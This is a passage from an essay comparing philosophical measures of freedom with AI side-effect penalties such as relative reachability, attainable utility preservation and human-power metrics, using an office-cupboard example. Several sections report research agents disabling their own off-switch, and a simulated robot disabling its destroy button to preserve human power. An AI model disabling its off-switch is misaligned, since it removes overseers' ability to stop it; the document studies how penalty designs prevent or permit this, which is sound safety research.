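Puppe and Xu prove that their rule avoids such cycles only under very restrictive conditions. Cycles are a serious problem when using the rule to choose between the three buildings, since each is worse than one of the others. They matter less for the cupboard, where we compare a set with a smaller part of itself. V avoids cycles because it gives each building a single number, but to calculate that number we need to know how much better one option is than another and how likely each taste is.

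Both methods start from what people might prefer. The philosopher Martin van Hees argued in 2010 that preference-based rankings may fail to capture even the specific value of freedom. He proposed a more general framework that builds on Puppe's essential options.

The earlier point about holding to a principle shows how a ranking could miss specific value. Suppose a woman wants to keep a promise, and would want to under any preference she might plausibly have (the example isn't his). Breaking it is never her best option, so V stays the same if somebody makes breaking it impossible. But she can no longer choose keeping it over breaking it, and that choice may have been part of what made keeping it valuable. V doesn't count this loss because it gives each option a fixed value under each taste, whatever else she could have done.

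This is a good reason not to equate "best for no plausible goal" with "worthless". We would need to ask both whether anyone would take an option and whether it adds to the value of the others. But this gives us no reason to value the empty cupboard, since resisting it doesn't make a visit to the library an achievement.

### What counts as one option?

Pattanaik and Xu's theorem applies once we have a list of options, but it gives no rule for making the list. Garnett's fridge with 500 identical cans of Coke could contain 500 options or only one, namely drinking a Coke. There is a case for 500, because taking one can is a different physical action from taking another. But a thirsty person has no reason to care which can she takes. Merging similar options doesn't solve the problem, because people disagree about which differences matter. Garnett points out that collectors can value similar items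 more as they acquire more of them.

How much the cupboard counts can depend heavily on how we list the options. We have been counting the library as one option, but suppose it holds 9,998 books and we count reading each book as a separate option. With the garden and the cupboard, the staff then have 10,000 options, and jamming the door removes one ten-thousandth of them instead of a third. The weight at which the robot would give up its shortcut rises from 0.3 to 1,000. Somebody else could make the cupboard important again by dividing it into hundreds of places to stand. Both lists are compatible with the three axioms.

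Measuring variety is one way to deal with near-copies, but it is hard to do without referring to preferences. In *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, van Hees (2004) examined several ways of ranking sets by how different their options are, and found that each led to an impossibility result, meaning no ranking could meet all the conditions. Much depends on how we measure the distance between an option and a set. V takes some account of variety without measuring distance, because a near-copy of an option people already have is rarely much better for any goal. But this again makes the value of an option depend on what people might want.

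Sugden's objection to neutral measurement goes deeper than the difficulty of choosing a sensible list. He argues that any non-arbitrary way of dividing up opportunity must rest on assumptions about what people normally or reasonably want to choose. But one of the main reasons to value opportunity is that people may develop in ways nobody expects, so any measure will be biased against originality. For example, if we divide the uses of the office into reading, walking and storage, we leave out any new activity somebody might invent in an empty room.

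Sugden applies the same objection to Carter's physical measure, which depends on how much a person can change the location of things. He asks why we should judge changes as a physicist would, when a biologist or an artist would see different changes as large or small.

Carter replied that we can have ethical reasons for choosing a value-free measure. He also accepts that his formula may need revising if it conflicts too much with our ordinary comparisons of freedom. Garnett thinks this reply may misread Sugden, who needn't be asking for a measure that we can justify without values. On Garnett's reading, Sugden argues that valuing originality commits us to being neutral between all conceivable ways of living, and that no measure can achieve this.

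Garnett still thinks Carter's general approach is right. If we value opportunity because it gives people room to develop in their own way, that reason should help us decide what counts as one. We can then argue about which measure is best instead of giving up on measurement. This seems a good answer to the claim that measurement is impossible, but it makes the count less independent of people's goals than it first appeared. If we want to leave room for discoveries, we should divide options more finely where people are more likely to discover something, so ten thousand books would get far more entries on the list than ten thousand places to stand in a cupboard.

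## What existing AI penalties count

An engineer who writes an option-preservation penalty has to decide what goes on the list of options, and the formula then applies that decision in every building the robot enters. The best-known formulas date from 2018 to 2020. They look different on paper, but in a later version of their 2018 paper Krakovna and colleagues showed that two of the main ones share a general form:

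deduction = penalty weight × Σ w(x) × f(V_x in the baseline − V_x now)

Each x is an item on the list, which may be a state of the world or a goal. V_x is how well the agent could do at x from a given situation, so the difference in brackets is how much the agent's prospects for x have fallen. The weight w(x) is how much x matters compared with the other items, and Σ adds up the results.

Whether the penalty counts the loss of an option nobody would use depends on which goals are on the list and how they are weighted. If being in the cupboard is on the list with any nonzero weight, V_x for that goal falls when the door jams, and the robot loses points. If the list contains only goals that are better achieved in the library or the garden, V_x stays the same for all of them, and the deduction is zero at any penalty weight.

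The function f determines whether the penalty counts improvements in the agent's prospects. One choice of f deducts only for drops, while another deducts for any change, up or down. Both treat the jammed door the same way, because jamming it removes an option and adds none, but only the second penalizes a robot for freeing a stuck door.

The office calculations below are not in the papers. They assume that the three places are the only outcomes, that distance doesn't matter, and that the robot and the staff can enter the same places.

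### Counting states

In relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, each x is a state of the world and V_x is how easily the agent can reach it. A state scores γ to the power N if the best route to it takes N steps, so the agent's current state scores 1. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away scores about 0.90, and a longer route lowers the score. If γ is 1, the score depends only on whether the agent can get there at all. Every state has the same weight, 1 divided by the number of states, and f counts improvements as zero, so the deduction is the average drop in reachability.

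When the cupboard door jams, reachability falls by 1 for the cupboard and by 0 for the library and the garden. The average is 1/3, the same figure we have used throughout the office example.

Krakovna and colleagues arrived at this count while fixing an earlier penalty, which depended only on how hard it was to get back to the baseline state. That penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. The same flaw affected agents in the gridworld where a box blocks the way. Every route past the box is irreversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of it, so agents with the earlier penalty took the shortest path and pushed the box into the corner. Agents with the relative reachability penalty took the longer path, because a box in a corner rules out more states than a box pushed to the side.

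The main reason for counting states was that greater damage gives a higher count. That is a good engineering reason, but it doesn't show that every state counted matters.

The figure of 1/3 also depends on treating a place as an option. A state in these formulas describes everything, including where the robot is and whether the door works. The office then has five states, because the robot can be in any of the three places with the door working, or in the library or the garden with the door jammed. At first the robot can reach all five, since it can jam the door later. Once the door is jammed, it can reach only two, so the loss is 3/5.

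Counting whole states has stranger results too. Suppose the robot permanently scratches a tile that nobody looks at. Every state with the scratch has a matching state without it that the robot can never get back to, so the scratch makes half of all states unreachable. Breaking a vase also makes half unreachable. If there are many vases and each can only be whole or broken, breaking the second makes another quarter of all states unreachable, the third an eighth and the tenth about a thousandth, so relative reachability rates a hundred broken vases as worse than one, but not quite twice as bad.

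### Random goals

Turner and colleagues replaced the list of states with a list of goals, in a method called attainable utility preservation. For each auxiliary goal, V_x is the most reward the agent could still collect if it switched to that goal. The agent's total reward is

task reward − λ × (total change in attainable reward) / (total attainable reward after doing nothing)

where λ is the penalty weight and both totals run over all the auxiliary goals. The division keeps the penalty from depending on the units in which the designer happens to write the goals.

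Turner and colleagues generated the goals at random, by giving every state a reward between 0 and 1. Five were enough, which is surprising because one might expect to need an enormous number before any resembled "don't cause side effects". The researchers take this as evidence that goals which look unrelated tend to depend on the same things. In their factory example, the same expensive equipment can make many kinds of widget, so breaking it interferes with many goals at once.

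They tested the method in five gridworlds, using 30 random goals by default. The full version got the best outcome in all five. It kept a crate out of a corner, didn't bump into a person pacing back and forth, left its off-switch working, didn't throw away a vase after rescuing it, and didn't stop a moving pallet. An ordinary learner with no penalty failed the first three. The results show that random goals can be enough to prevent some obvious kinds of damage, but the environments are too small to show how the method would perform in a real building.

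For the office, suppose each random goal gives each of the three places a value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The cupboard is the best place for one goal in three, and for those goals it beats the next best place by 1/4 on average. The average loss from jamming the door is therefore 1/3 × 1/4, or 1/12.

With n places, the chance that the lost one was the best is 1/n, and the best beats the next best by 1/(n + 1) on average, so the average loss is 1/(n(n + 1)). As n grows, this shrinks much faster than the 1/n loss in a plain count. With a hundred places, losing one is a loss of 1/100 in a count but only 1/10,100 on average with random goals, because the lost place is rarely the best and the next best is usually nearly as good. Averaging over random goals therefore partly accounts for substitutes, which a plain count doesn't.

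The division in the formula raises the loss slightly. The best of three places is worth 3/4 on average, so with many random goals the scaled loss is about 1/12 divided by 3/4, or 1/9. Since the shortcut earns 0.1 extra reward, the robot takes the long route only if λ is above 0.9. Turner and colleagues used 0.67 by default, and at that value the robot would jam the door. In their gridworlds, agents never finished the task with λ above 1, so a designer who wanted to protect the cupboard this way might have to choose a λ between about 0.9 and 1.

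A short list of goals can also miss a loss by chance. With five random goals, there is a 13% chance that none of them ranks the cupboard first, in which case the penalty counts no loss. With 30 goals, the chance is about five in a million. The penalty is just as likely to miss the library, because random goals are chosen without regard to what the staff want.

### A uniform guess about the next task

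In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues derived a similar method from the possibility that someone will give the agent another task afterwards. The agent receives a bonus for being able to do that task well:

bonus = β × Σ F(i) × V_i

F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, V_i is how well the agent could do it, and β is the importance of the next task relative to the current one. Each possible task is to reach one particular state, and all are equally likely.

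In the office, the robot can do all three possible tasks before the door jams and two afterwards, so the loss is again 1/3. This follows from the paper's general result that, when actions have predictable effects, the version with a baseline gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

The baseline stops the agent from protecting options that would have disappeared anyway. To calculate the bonus for each task, we imagine two agents attempting it. One starts where the real agent is now, and the other starts where things would be if the real agent had done nothing. The real agent gets credit only once both imagined agents have reached the goal, so it gains nothing from saving a dish that a customer would otherwise have eaten. In the conveyor-belt restaurant, the exact method interfered with the sushi in every episode without the baseline and in none with it. An approximation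 interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

A harder test used mazes in which boxes stood between the agent and some coins. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so an agent that earned a bonus only for being able to return to its starting state lost the bonus whatever it did. It therefore pushed the boxes against walls to reach the coins faster, spoiling both boxes in one maze and all three in another. With the future-task bonus, the exact method spoiled no boxes in the smaller maze. It ran out of memory in the larger one, where the approximation spoiled about one box per episode.

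Nobody in these mazes has a use for the boxes. The agent keeps them movable because a uniform F includes tasks that involve moving them, and the researchers count a stuck box as a side effect. The experiment therefore shows that the method protects options without information about how they would be used, but it can't show that protecting them is worthwhile, since no one in the maze would have been worse off if the boxes had got stuck.

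We can remove the cupboard's protection by changing only F. If the staff will only ever ask for the library or the garden, F is 1/2 for each of these and 0 for the cupboard, so jamming the door adds no penalty. If one request in 10,000 concerns the cupboard, the loss is 0.0001, and the robot gives up its shortcut only if β is above 1,000. This is the same calculation as in Kreps's account of flexibility, with possible next tasks in place of possible tastes.

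### Losses that come later

A penalty may not count the loss of an option even when that option is on its list. Suppose the shortcut only loosens a hinge, and the door jams an hour later. If the penalty compares what happens after each step with what would have happened had the robot skipped that one step, the two may never differ. The door works when the robot passes, whether or not it takes the shortcut, and by the time the door jams, it would have jammed whatever the robot did next.

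Turner and colleagues found a version of this problem with the off-switch. An agent that doesn't disable the switch will soon shut down, so disabling it greatly increases what the agent can achieve. In an illustration where the only auxiliary goal is staying switched on, the full difference would be 250 points at the discount factor used in their experiments, but comparing one step with the next captures only 1 point. The agents that compared single steps disabled the switch unless the penalty weight was above 1. Simulating several more steps of doing nothing from both situations and comparing the results solved the problem in this gridworld.

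That solution can fail in other cases. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to open a door to leave the house and go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Because of the simulation, the agent loses points for the vase when it opens the door, which it has to do anyway. Once outside, it has no reason to close the door, because the broken vase is now the default outcome. Comparing with a world where the agent never acted gives it a reason to close the door, so they recommend that baseline. A robot with the same baseline would still lose points for the office door an hour after it loosened the hinge.

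### What the count is for

No argument for random goals or future tasks includes the claim that options matter in themselves. Turner and colleagues consider random goals useful because protecting them tends to protect the unknown correct goal, even when that goal isn't on the list. If we knew that the correct goal had nothing to do with the cupboard, and that no other useful option depended on it, this argument would give us no reason to keep the door working.

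The 2020 argument also depends on ignorance. A uniform F is a simple starting point for a designer who doesn't know the next task, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest that later work could learn F from human feedback. That would improve the penalty by their own standard, but the cupboard would lose its protection, because a good model of the staff would give tasks that use it a probability close to zero.

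People who think freedom matters as such should be uneasy about that improvement. On Carter's view, the staff lose the same amount of freedom when the door jams, however well the designer models what they want. But as the model improved, the penalty would protect less of this freedom. A designer who would happily replace the uniform list with a learned one was using the count as a substitute for knowing what the staff want.

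Even on the instrumental view, a designer has a practical reason to keep some of the uniform list, because a learned F can be wrong and is likely to be most wrong about requests nobody has made yet. The designer could give 99% of the weight to the learned tasks and spread the other 1% equally over all possible tasks. With three places, the cupboard would then get a weight of 1/300, and the robot would jam the door unless β was above 30.

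### The agent's options and other people's

The penalties so far measure what the agent can do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that future tasks and attainable utility preservation both protect the agent's own options. The philosophers were discussing people's freedom, which is different from the agent's options even when protecting one also protects the other.

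In the office, the robot and the staff lose the same option because the jammed door shuts everyone out. But suppose the robot is flat enough to slide under the door. It can still enter all three places, so its own options haven't changed and it loses no points, although the staff can now enter only two. Or suppose the shortcut damages the robot's gripper, so that it can no longer open a ceiling duct that no person could fit through. The robot loses points, although the staff have lost nothing.

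The same gap appears in the gridworld tests, where an agent that bumps into the pacing person removes them from the grid. Turner and colleagues' agent avoids this because removing the person changes which goals the agent itself can achieve. Its penalty doesn't count what the person could have gone on to do.

Disabling its off-switch lets an agent do more but takes away people's option to stop it. A penalty that counts only reductions in what the agent can do therefore deducts nothing. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, relative reachability and a version of their own method that counted only reductions both let the agent disable the switch. Their full method also penalizes increases, and its agent left the switch alone. Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference between the two kinds of penalty when they compared outcomes with a world in which the agent did nothing.

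Deducting points for improvements works here, but it is a crude way to protect people's options. A robot that frees a stuck door also changes what it can do, so it loses points for making the office more open. Krakovna and colleagues note that the penalty can discourage useful changes like this. If the penalty measured people's options directly, disabling the switch would count as a loss and freeing the door as a gain.

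Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, took this more direct route. Their agent doesn't need to know who will use the place after it. It has a set of value functions, each of which describes how well somebody could do from a given situation, and a probability for each one. When the agent finishes, it receives

α₁ × its own reward + γα₂ × Σ P(V) × V(final state)

where P(V) is the probability of each value function and γ discounts the future slightly. They call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". With α₂ at zero the agent cares only about its own task, and a high α₂ makes it work mainly for others.

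One version gives the agent no credit for leaving others better off than it found them. It replaces each V(final state) with the smaller of V(final state) and V(initial state), which equals V(initial state) minus any drop. V(initial state) is a constant that the agent can't affect, so only the weighted sum of drops matters. This is another example of the general form, with other people's prospects on the list instead of the agent's.

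Their experiments show that an agent can be considerate while giving up little. Two agents, working at the same time, each needed the only key to a factory. When α₂ was zero, the first agent left with the key and the second scored −123. Putting the key back lowered the first agent's score by 1 point and raised the second's to −33. The first agent needed very little concern for the other to do this, since any α₂ above about 0.011 was enough. When α₂ was above 1, the first agent let the second go first, which shifted the loss from one to the other without improving their combined score.

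This design protects the cupboard only if at least one of the value functions assigns value to using it. If the set contains only the staff's two plausible goals, the loss counts as zero. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues therefore come closest to the view that only use matters, although they also speak of people's agency. They acknowledge that they don't explain how to obtain a realistic set of value functions, and that different people's rewards may not be on the same scale.

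Counting people's options also requires deciding whose options to count. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied assistants that help one user in a space shared with a bystander. Depending on the assistant's objective and abilities, helping the user reduced the bystander's control over events in 27% to 96% of the gridworlds they generated. A delivery robot that worked only for the library's staff could similarly make the office worse for everyone else.

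### Measuring people's power over all possible goals

The most developed recent proposal is Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). It describes a robot with no task of its own. The robot's only objective is to increase the power of everyone affected, measured as their ability to achieve a wide range of goals, now and later. Heitzig and Potham avoid guessing people's actual goals because these change and are hard to infer from behaviour.

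One test of the idea used a small gridworld where a locked door stood between a person and the green square they wanted to reach. The robot didn't know the person's goal and treated every open cell as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is encouraging, because nobody had told the robot to open anything. But the person's actual goal played no part in the robot's objective, so it would have done the same even if nobody had wanted anything behind the door.

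*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, August 2026) gave the measure a firmer basis by deriving it from axioms. A goal is a set of states in which a person would have what they wanted. Three of the axioms matter most for the cupboard.

1. *Coverage.* Every state belongs to at least one possible goal.
2. *Neutrality.* A person's power depends on how many goals they can achieve and how reliably, whichever goals those are.
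3. *Monotonicity.* If a person becomes better able to achieve any one goal, and no worse at the others, their power increases.

Further axioms fix the shape of the formula. One ensures that adding an impossible goal to the list changes nothing. Another favours reliability, so that someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than someone who can choose between two coin tosses. A third makes power add up when a person faces two unrelated situations. The result is

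power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where C(g) is the probability that the person achieves goal g, reduced if it takes a long time, and the sum runs over all possible goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham argue that 2 is a natural choice. The answer is in bits, so doubling the number of goals a person can be sure of achieving adds one bit. With ζ at 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit, and a choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes gives none.

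If each place in the office is a separate goal, each staff member can be sure of achieving three goals before the door jams and two afterwards, and so loses log₂ 3 − log₂ 2, or 0.585 bits. If we deducted the bits lost as a penalty, the robot would take the long route at any penalty weight above 0.17.

The table shows the penalty for losing one option under each measure as the number of options grows. The rows use different units, so it makes more sense to compare how quickly the penalties fall than how large they are.

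| What the measure counts | Loss with 3 places | With 10 places | With 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| States or future tasks, all equally | 1/3 | 1/10 | 1/100 |
| Random goals (average, before scaling) | 1/12 | 1/110 | 1/10,100 |
| People's power, in bits | 0.585 | 0.152 | 0.014 |
| Only goals that other places serve better | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figure of 0.585 depends on the list of goals, and coverage doesn't settle what that list should be. We could satisfy coverage with two goals, "being in the garden" and "being in the library or the cupboard". The staff would then lose no bits when the door is jammed, because they could still achieve both. Coverage also seems to require a goal of staying in the corridor, where the staff start. If we add that to the original three goals, jamming the door takes them from four achievable goals to three, a loss of 0.415 bits.

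Heitzig and Potham recognise that a badly chosen list of goals can distort the measure, for example when some goals appear in many more variations than others. One remedy they suggest is to make every possible state a goal, which would put the cupboard on the list. In the 2025 paper they had considered a similar choice but thought it too specific for complex environments, partly because the results would change whenever somebody made the model of the world more detailed. This is again the problem of deciding what counts as one option, which the axioms don't remove.

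### What neutrality costs

Neutrality resembles Pattanaik and Xu's axiom that all sets with one option offer the same freedom, and has similarly awkward results. The staff lose 0.585 bits when they lose the library, the same as when they lose the cupboard.

It also misses exchanges of one option for another. Suppose the office has a second useless cupboard whose door is stuck, and the robot frees that door but jams the library's. The staff can still achieve three goals, so their power hasn't changed. Relative reachability registers the loss because it counts drops in access to each place separately and ignores gains, so losing one place out of four adds a penalty of 1/4. Krakovna and colleagues made the same complaint about an older measure called empowerment, which tracks how much control an agent's actions give it over the future. An agent could replace the sushi on the belt with a vase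 and have as much empowerment as before.

A measure that adds up people's options before comparing the total with the baseline treats those options as interchangeable. Comparing each option with the baseline before adding avoids this, so someone who wants the robot to respect people's existing options, and not just promote their freedom overall, has a reason to compare first.

Neutrality matters most when people have few options. To combine different people's power, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives more weight to people with less power. At the setting they chose in 2025, if two people start with equal power, no gain to one can make up for reducing the other's options from two to one. If Ana and Ben could each go to a library or a useless cupboard, a robot following this rule would not jam Ana's cupboard shut to open a thousand new rooms to Ben, even if Ana had never wanted to go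 in. The rule makes sense when the second option is a different job or a way out of a marriage, but it is hard to defend when the option is a useless cupboard.

The power measure doesn't always favour longer lists, however. It allows for people's mistakes, and people make more of them when they have more to choose from. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number of options is roughly

(e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

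where β here stands for how reliably the person picks what they want. With β at 3 and ζ at 2, the best menu has about 19 entries. A software assistant that cut a menu from 59 entries to 19 would raise the user's power from about 1.96 to 2.40 bits, so the measure can approve of tidying up, which a plain count of entries never does. But neutrality means that the gain would be the same if the assistant removed the forty entries people used most.

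The most worrying result is that a robot may disable the button that destroys it, an option many people would insist on keeping. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. In one simulation, a person had 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot left the pause button working if the chance of the person pressing it was below about one in eleven, but it disabled the destroy button unless the chance of anyone using it was negligible. Being able to destroy the robot gives the person one more bit, but if they destroyed it, they would permanently lose ten. The robot removes one very important option to protect many others because its measure has no way to mark that option as important.

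Heitzig and Potham give a broader reason for counting unused options than earlier designers did. They describe the ability to pursue diverse goals as essential for wellbeing, and they mention several moral traditions that support a duty to empower people. This is compatible with the view that options have value beyond their use, but the main reason they give for including every goal is still that a robot can't reliably tell which goals people have.

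They also suggest a compromise in which the robot gradually learns what people want and weights the goals accordingly. The sum over goals then becomes an average, and losing an option that a person could be sure of reaching adds a penalty of −log₂(1 − p) bits, where p is the weight of the corresponding goal. With three equally weighted places, the penalty is again 0.585 bits. If the robot learns that there is only a 1% chance that anyone wants the cupboard, the penalty falls to 0.0145 bits, and if the chance is zero, there is no penalty.

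## Can a penalty ignore what people care about?

If a penalty weights every goal equally, its designer doesn't have to find out what people want. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Reversible changes* (2019) that no useful penalty can ignore what people want, because only human preferences separate the losses that matter from those that don't. Several people replied to him on the AI Alignment Forum, including Victoria Krakovna and Alexander Turner, who led the work on the best-known penalties. If Armstrong is right, designers have to decide which goals to protect and how to treat goals that nobody seems to have.

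### The bucket by the pool

A robot can reach its destination by wading through a shallow pool. A bucket stands in front of the pool, filled with water that has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. The fastest route is to run straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool on the way.

Whether anyone could undo emptying a bucket of water into a pool depends on what people care about. If they just want a bucket of water, they can refill it from the pool. Restoring the exact balance of salts would take a lot of difficult work, and nobody could recover the same molecules. Armstrong imagines that the water might be ordinary, carefully balanced for an industrial process, or from the last bath that a person's adored husband took before he died.

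His argument has four steps.

1. Almost everything a robot does rules out some outcomes for ever, and some possible goal needs each of those outcomes.
2. A robot that refused to do irreparable harm to any possible goal would therefore do nothing at all.
3. So a useful robot must be willing to kick the bucket in some cases and not in others.
4. Only human preferences determine which cases are which.

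The first step is hard to deny if a "possible goal" can be anything we can describe. Even a robot that walks around the bucket and wades across the pool permanently mixes the water, which would be a disaster for someone whose only goal was to keep every water molecule in place.

Turner replied that attainable utility preservation hardly depends on literal reversibility. He thought a reasonably farsighted agent would walk around the bucket, since kicking it over would disturb most auxiliary goals. But goals detailed enough to be affected by a change in the salts would probably be affected by wading too. Turner also pointed out that when an agent sees only part of its environment, its auxiliary goals concern what its sensors detect, so nobody has to list molecules. Still, a camera can't distinguish the husband's bath water from any other water.

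### A trade-off instead of a ban

Replying to Armstrong, Krakovna challenges the second step. A penalty discourages an action without forbidding it, as the omelette example illustrated. If there is a fire at the other end of the pool, the designer can set a low penalty weight, and the robot will kick the bucket over to get there. Armstrong agreed that the weight can represent how much the bucket matters compared with the task.

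One useful test of a safety rule is whether a system could satisfy it by doing nothing. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) notes that completely shutting down a system satisfies any limit on risk but fails any requirement to provide some service. It also calls for research into cases where nobody can separate the effects a rule should prohibit from the service people need.

But a single weight applies equally to every bucket. To use invented numbers, suppose going around a bucket costs the robot 0.2 points of reward, and the penalty counts kicking it as a loss of 0.1, whatever it contains. If the weight is above 2, the robot walks around every bucket, including those full of ordinary water, and if it is below 2, the robot kicks every bucket, including the one with the husband's bath water. The designer can lower the weight for a fire, but would have to know whose water is in each bucket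 to choose a different weight for each one.

Some newer designs are closer to a ban, so Krakovna's reply doesn't help them. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks five objectives for an agent. Obeying people, keeping the off-switch available and telling the truth come first, followed by a version of attainable utility preservation, and the task comes last. The gaps between the weights are so large that the task reward can't outweigh a loss on the safety objectives. Under the formal guarantee, an irreversible step also counts as a failure, separately from acting without approval.

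That is a reasonable way to protect an off-switch, but it makes the list of auxiliary goals very important. If the list included being in the office cupboard, the robot would not jam the door, even to save hours of work. Nayebi leaves the list open because the proofs don't need a particular one. Anyone using the design would have to choose the goals, and Armstrong's argument applies to that choice.

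### Can costs and consequences replace preferences?

Michael Cohen's reply challenges the fourth step. For most goals, he suggests, it doesn't matter which atoms are in the bucket, so an agent that kicks it over and refills it ends up about as well off as before. If a salt mixture is expensive to recreate, the agent's prospects for any goal that uses it fall by roughly that expense. Few goals need a mixture that has few economic uses. The penalty would then be larger for the industrial bucket than for the ordinary one without using any information about human preferences. Cohen was very unsure whether the method would work this way.

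Relative reachability, discounted by 0.99 a step as before, illustrates his point. Suppose refilling the ordinary bucket takes one step and rebalancing the salts in the industrial one takes fifty. The score for getting the bucket back falls from 1 to 0.99 for the ordinary bucket and to about 0.6 for the industrial one. The losses are 0.01 and about 0.4, so the penalty protects the industrial bucket much more strongly.

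But the cost of a repair is a poor guide to whether anyone wants it. The husband's bucket of bath water has no economic use, and almost any goal that needs water could use other water, so the average loss across goals would be tiny. The penalty would therefore give the least protection to a bucket that somebody would grieve over. Conversely, the office cupboard's jammed door may be expensive to free even if nobody minds that it is stuck.

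Donald Hobson proposed looking at consequences instead. Suppose slightly different water would make a nuclear reactor explode. The robot can recognise that this bucket is special because a small difference in the water leads to a huge difference later. One of his simpler rules is that the robot mustn't knowingly affect large amounts of energy. It could then shuffle a pack of cards, and it needn't worry that its movements might cause a hurricane by chance, since they are just as likely to prevent one. But it couldn't twitch its elbow in a way it knew would cause a hurricane.

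This is a clever way to separate accidental effects from deliberate ones, and it would rule out some catastrophes, but it doesn't identify which effects are bad. Steering a hurricane away from a city could take as much energy as steering it towards one. Armstrong answered that what people accept as "similar enough" doesn't follow physical measures. Purple-tinted alcohol will do if we just need some liquid, but nothing can replace the bath water.

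Costs and consequences can therefore distinguish some losses from others without information about anyone's preferences. They work best for losses that would upset many different plans, and fail for things that matter to one person for personal reasons. Krakovna made the same point in the discussion, saying that a measure with no information about human preferences can give the same penalty for kicking a bucket that somebody treasures as for kicking one that nobody does. She later told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a measure without this information probably can't be useful, a view she credited to Rohin Shah.

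### How much does a penalty need to know?

A robot still needn't learn everything people value before it can cross a pool. Krakovna suggested giving different states or goals different weights, and thought a designer could do this with less information than learning human values in general requires. Armstrong said they then agreed fully. He had argued only that a penalty needs some human preferences. He thought it didn't need all of them, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact.

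Mistakes may also do less damage in a penalty than in an agent's main goal. Matthew Barnett, commenting on one of Turner's posts, argued that pursuing a slightly wrong goal as far as possible might be catastrophic, but that a penalty with slightly wrong auxiliary goals probably wouldn't fail in the same way. This is plausible, since a robot that protects the wrong cupboard usually just wastes time. The argument is less reassuring when the error leaves something off the list.

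One way to learn what people care about is to look at how they have already arranged a place. Krakovna raised this possibility, and *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* tested it. The robot assumes that a person, Alice, was acting for a while before it arrived, and works out which preferences would best explain what it now sees. In the toy train task, only one of the original two batteries is left and the train is still running, so the robot infers that Alice wants the train to run and doesn't mind using up batteries. It also succeeded at the harder version of the task, where both penalties had failed.

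A robot using the same method broke a vase that those penalties protected. The vase was far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal, so the robot could not infer from the intact vase whether she cared about it. It gave broken vases a weight close to zero and walked through this one on the way to its own goal. This result depends on the robot knowing where Alice started. If it had thought she might have started anywhere, it would have considered routes on which she could have broken the vase.

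The robot had treated a lack of evidence that Alice cared as evidence that she didn't. A robot in the office could make the same mistake if it never saw anyone open a cupboard, because a cupboard kept for emergencies would look as neglected as a useless one.

Heitzig and Potham suggest building the list of possible human goals from what large language models have learned about goals in general, so that the robot needs no data on what a particular person wants. That would help with deciding what to put on the list, but it also means that a design they call goal-agnostic could use information about human preferences to decide what counts as a goal. They warn that a convenient but inaccurate set of goals could lead to wishful thinking.

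But an agent may correctly identify what matters and still not act on it. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether language-model agents will use extra fuel to avoid killing animals when their task never mentions the harm. It distinguishes how much fuel a model will use from the model's statements about animals, and reports that the difference appears to be significant. So a model that can explain why bath water might be precious may still not take the longer route.

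Designers can instead label which actions have serious effects. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes small models trained to ask for confirmation before using certain software tools. A model that never saw labels describing the tools' effects learned to ask based on the tools' names, and asked much less often when the tools were new. One of the training recipes therefore put the labels in the tools' descriptions. Whoever writes those labels supplies the preferences that Armstrong thought were necessary, but only for losses they have thought of.

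### Turner's theory of impact

Turner thought Armstrong had framed the problem wrongly, and that designers shouldn't ask an agent to look at the world and work out what would affect people. He set out his own view in a series of posts under the name TurnTrout. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019) mainly argues that an event is a big deal to someone when it changes how well they can get what they want. On this view, objects and states of the world matter only because of what they mean to some agent.

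His example is a rearrangement of stars that nobody can ever reach. The physical change is enormous, but it doesn't matter to us. Kaj Sotala, a commenter, used money as an example. A pile of money fifty steps away is useful because we can walk over and spend it. If the money is on the moon, moving it to another star system makes no practical difference, because we can't get it in either place.

Turner also distinguishes two kinds of impact. Some events matter only to agents with particular values. If we learned that people were being tortured on a distant planet, we would be horrified, but a robot that cared only about collecting pebbles wouldn't mind. Other events matter to the agents who are there, almost regardless of their goals. If the robot lived on Earth, an asteroid strike would be terrible for it too, because it couldn't collect pebbles after being destroyed.

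This distinction helps explain why random goals can protect things that nearly every plan depends on, such as the factory equipment. The bath water matters to one person because of her particular values, and a random list of goals will probably miss it. The cupboard matters in neither way, because the staff don't value it and very few other goals would need it.

Turner can accept that his method may miss the bath water, because he mainly wants to stop an agent from catastrophically taking away people's power to get what they want. If people keep that power, they can still tell the agent what to do. This is a good answer if the worry is a powerful AI seizing control, but it does little to help the widow. She can give the robot better instructions tomorrow, but she can't get the water back. Armstrong and Turner disagree partly because they want a penalty to do different things.

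### What the stars show about unused options

Moving the stars took no options from anyone, because nobody could reach them before the move either. Carter could therefore agree that nothing bad happened. The example is a good argument against the view that changes to the world matter in themselves. It doesn't settle the question of the cupboard, even though neither change affects anyone's plans, because it doesn't test whether options matter in themselves.

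To test that, we would need a star that people could have visited. Suppose it drifts out of range, but for every purpose anyone plausibly has, some nearer star would be better. People have lost an option, and Turner's theory still implies that the loss doesn't matter. But this is the cupboard example on a larger scale, so anyone who was unsure about the cupboard will probably be unsure about the star.

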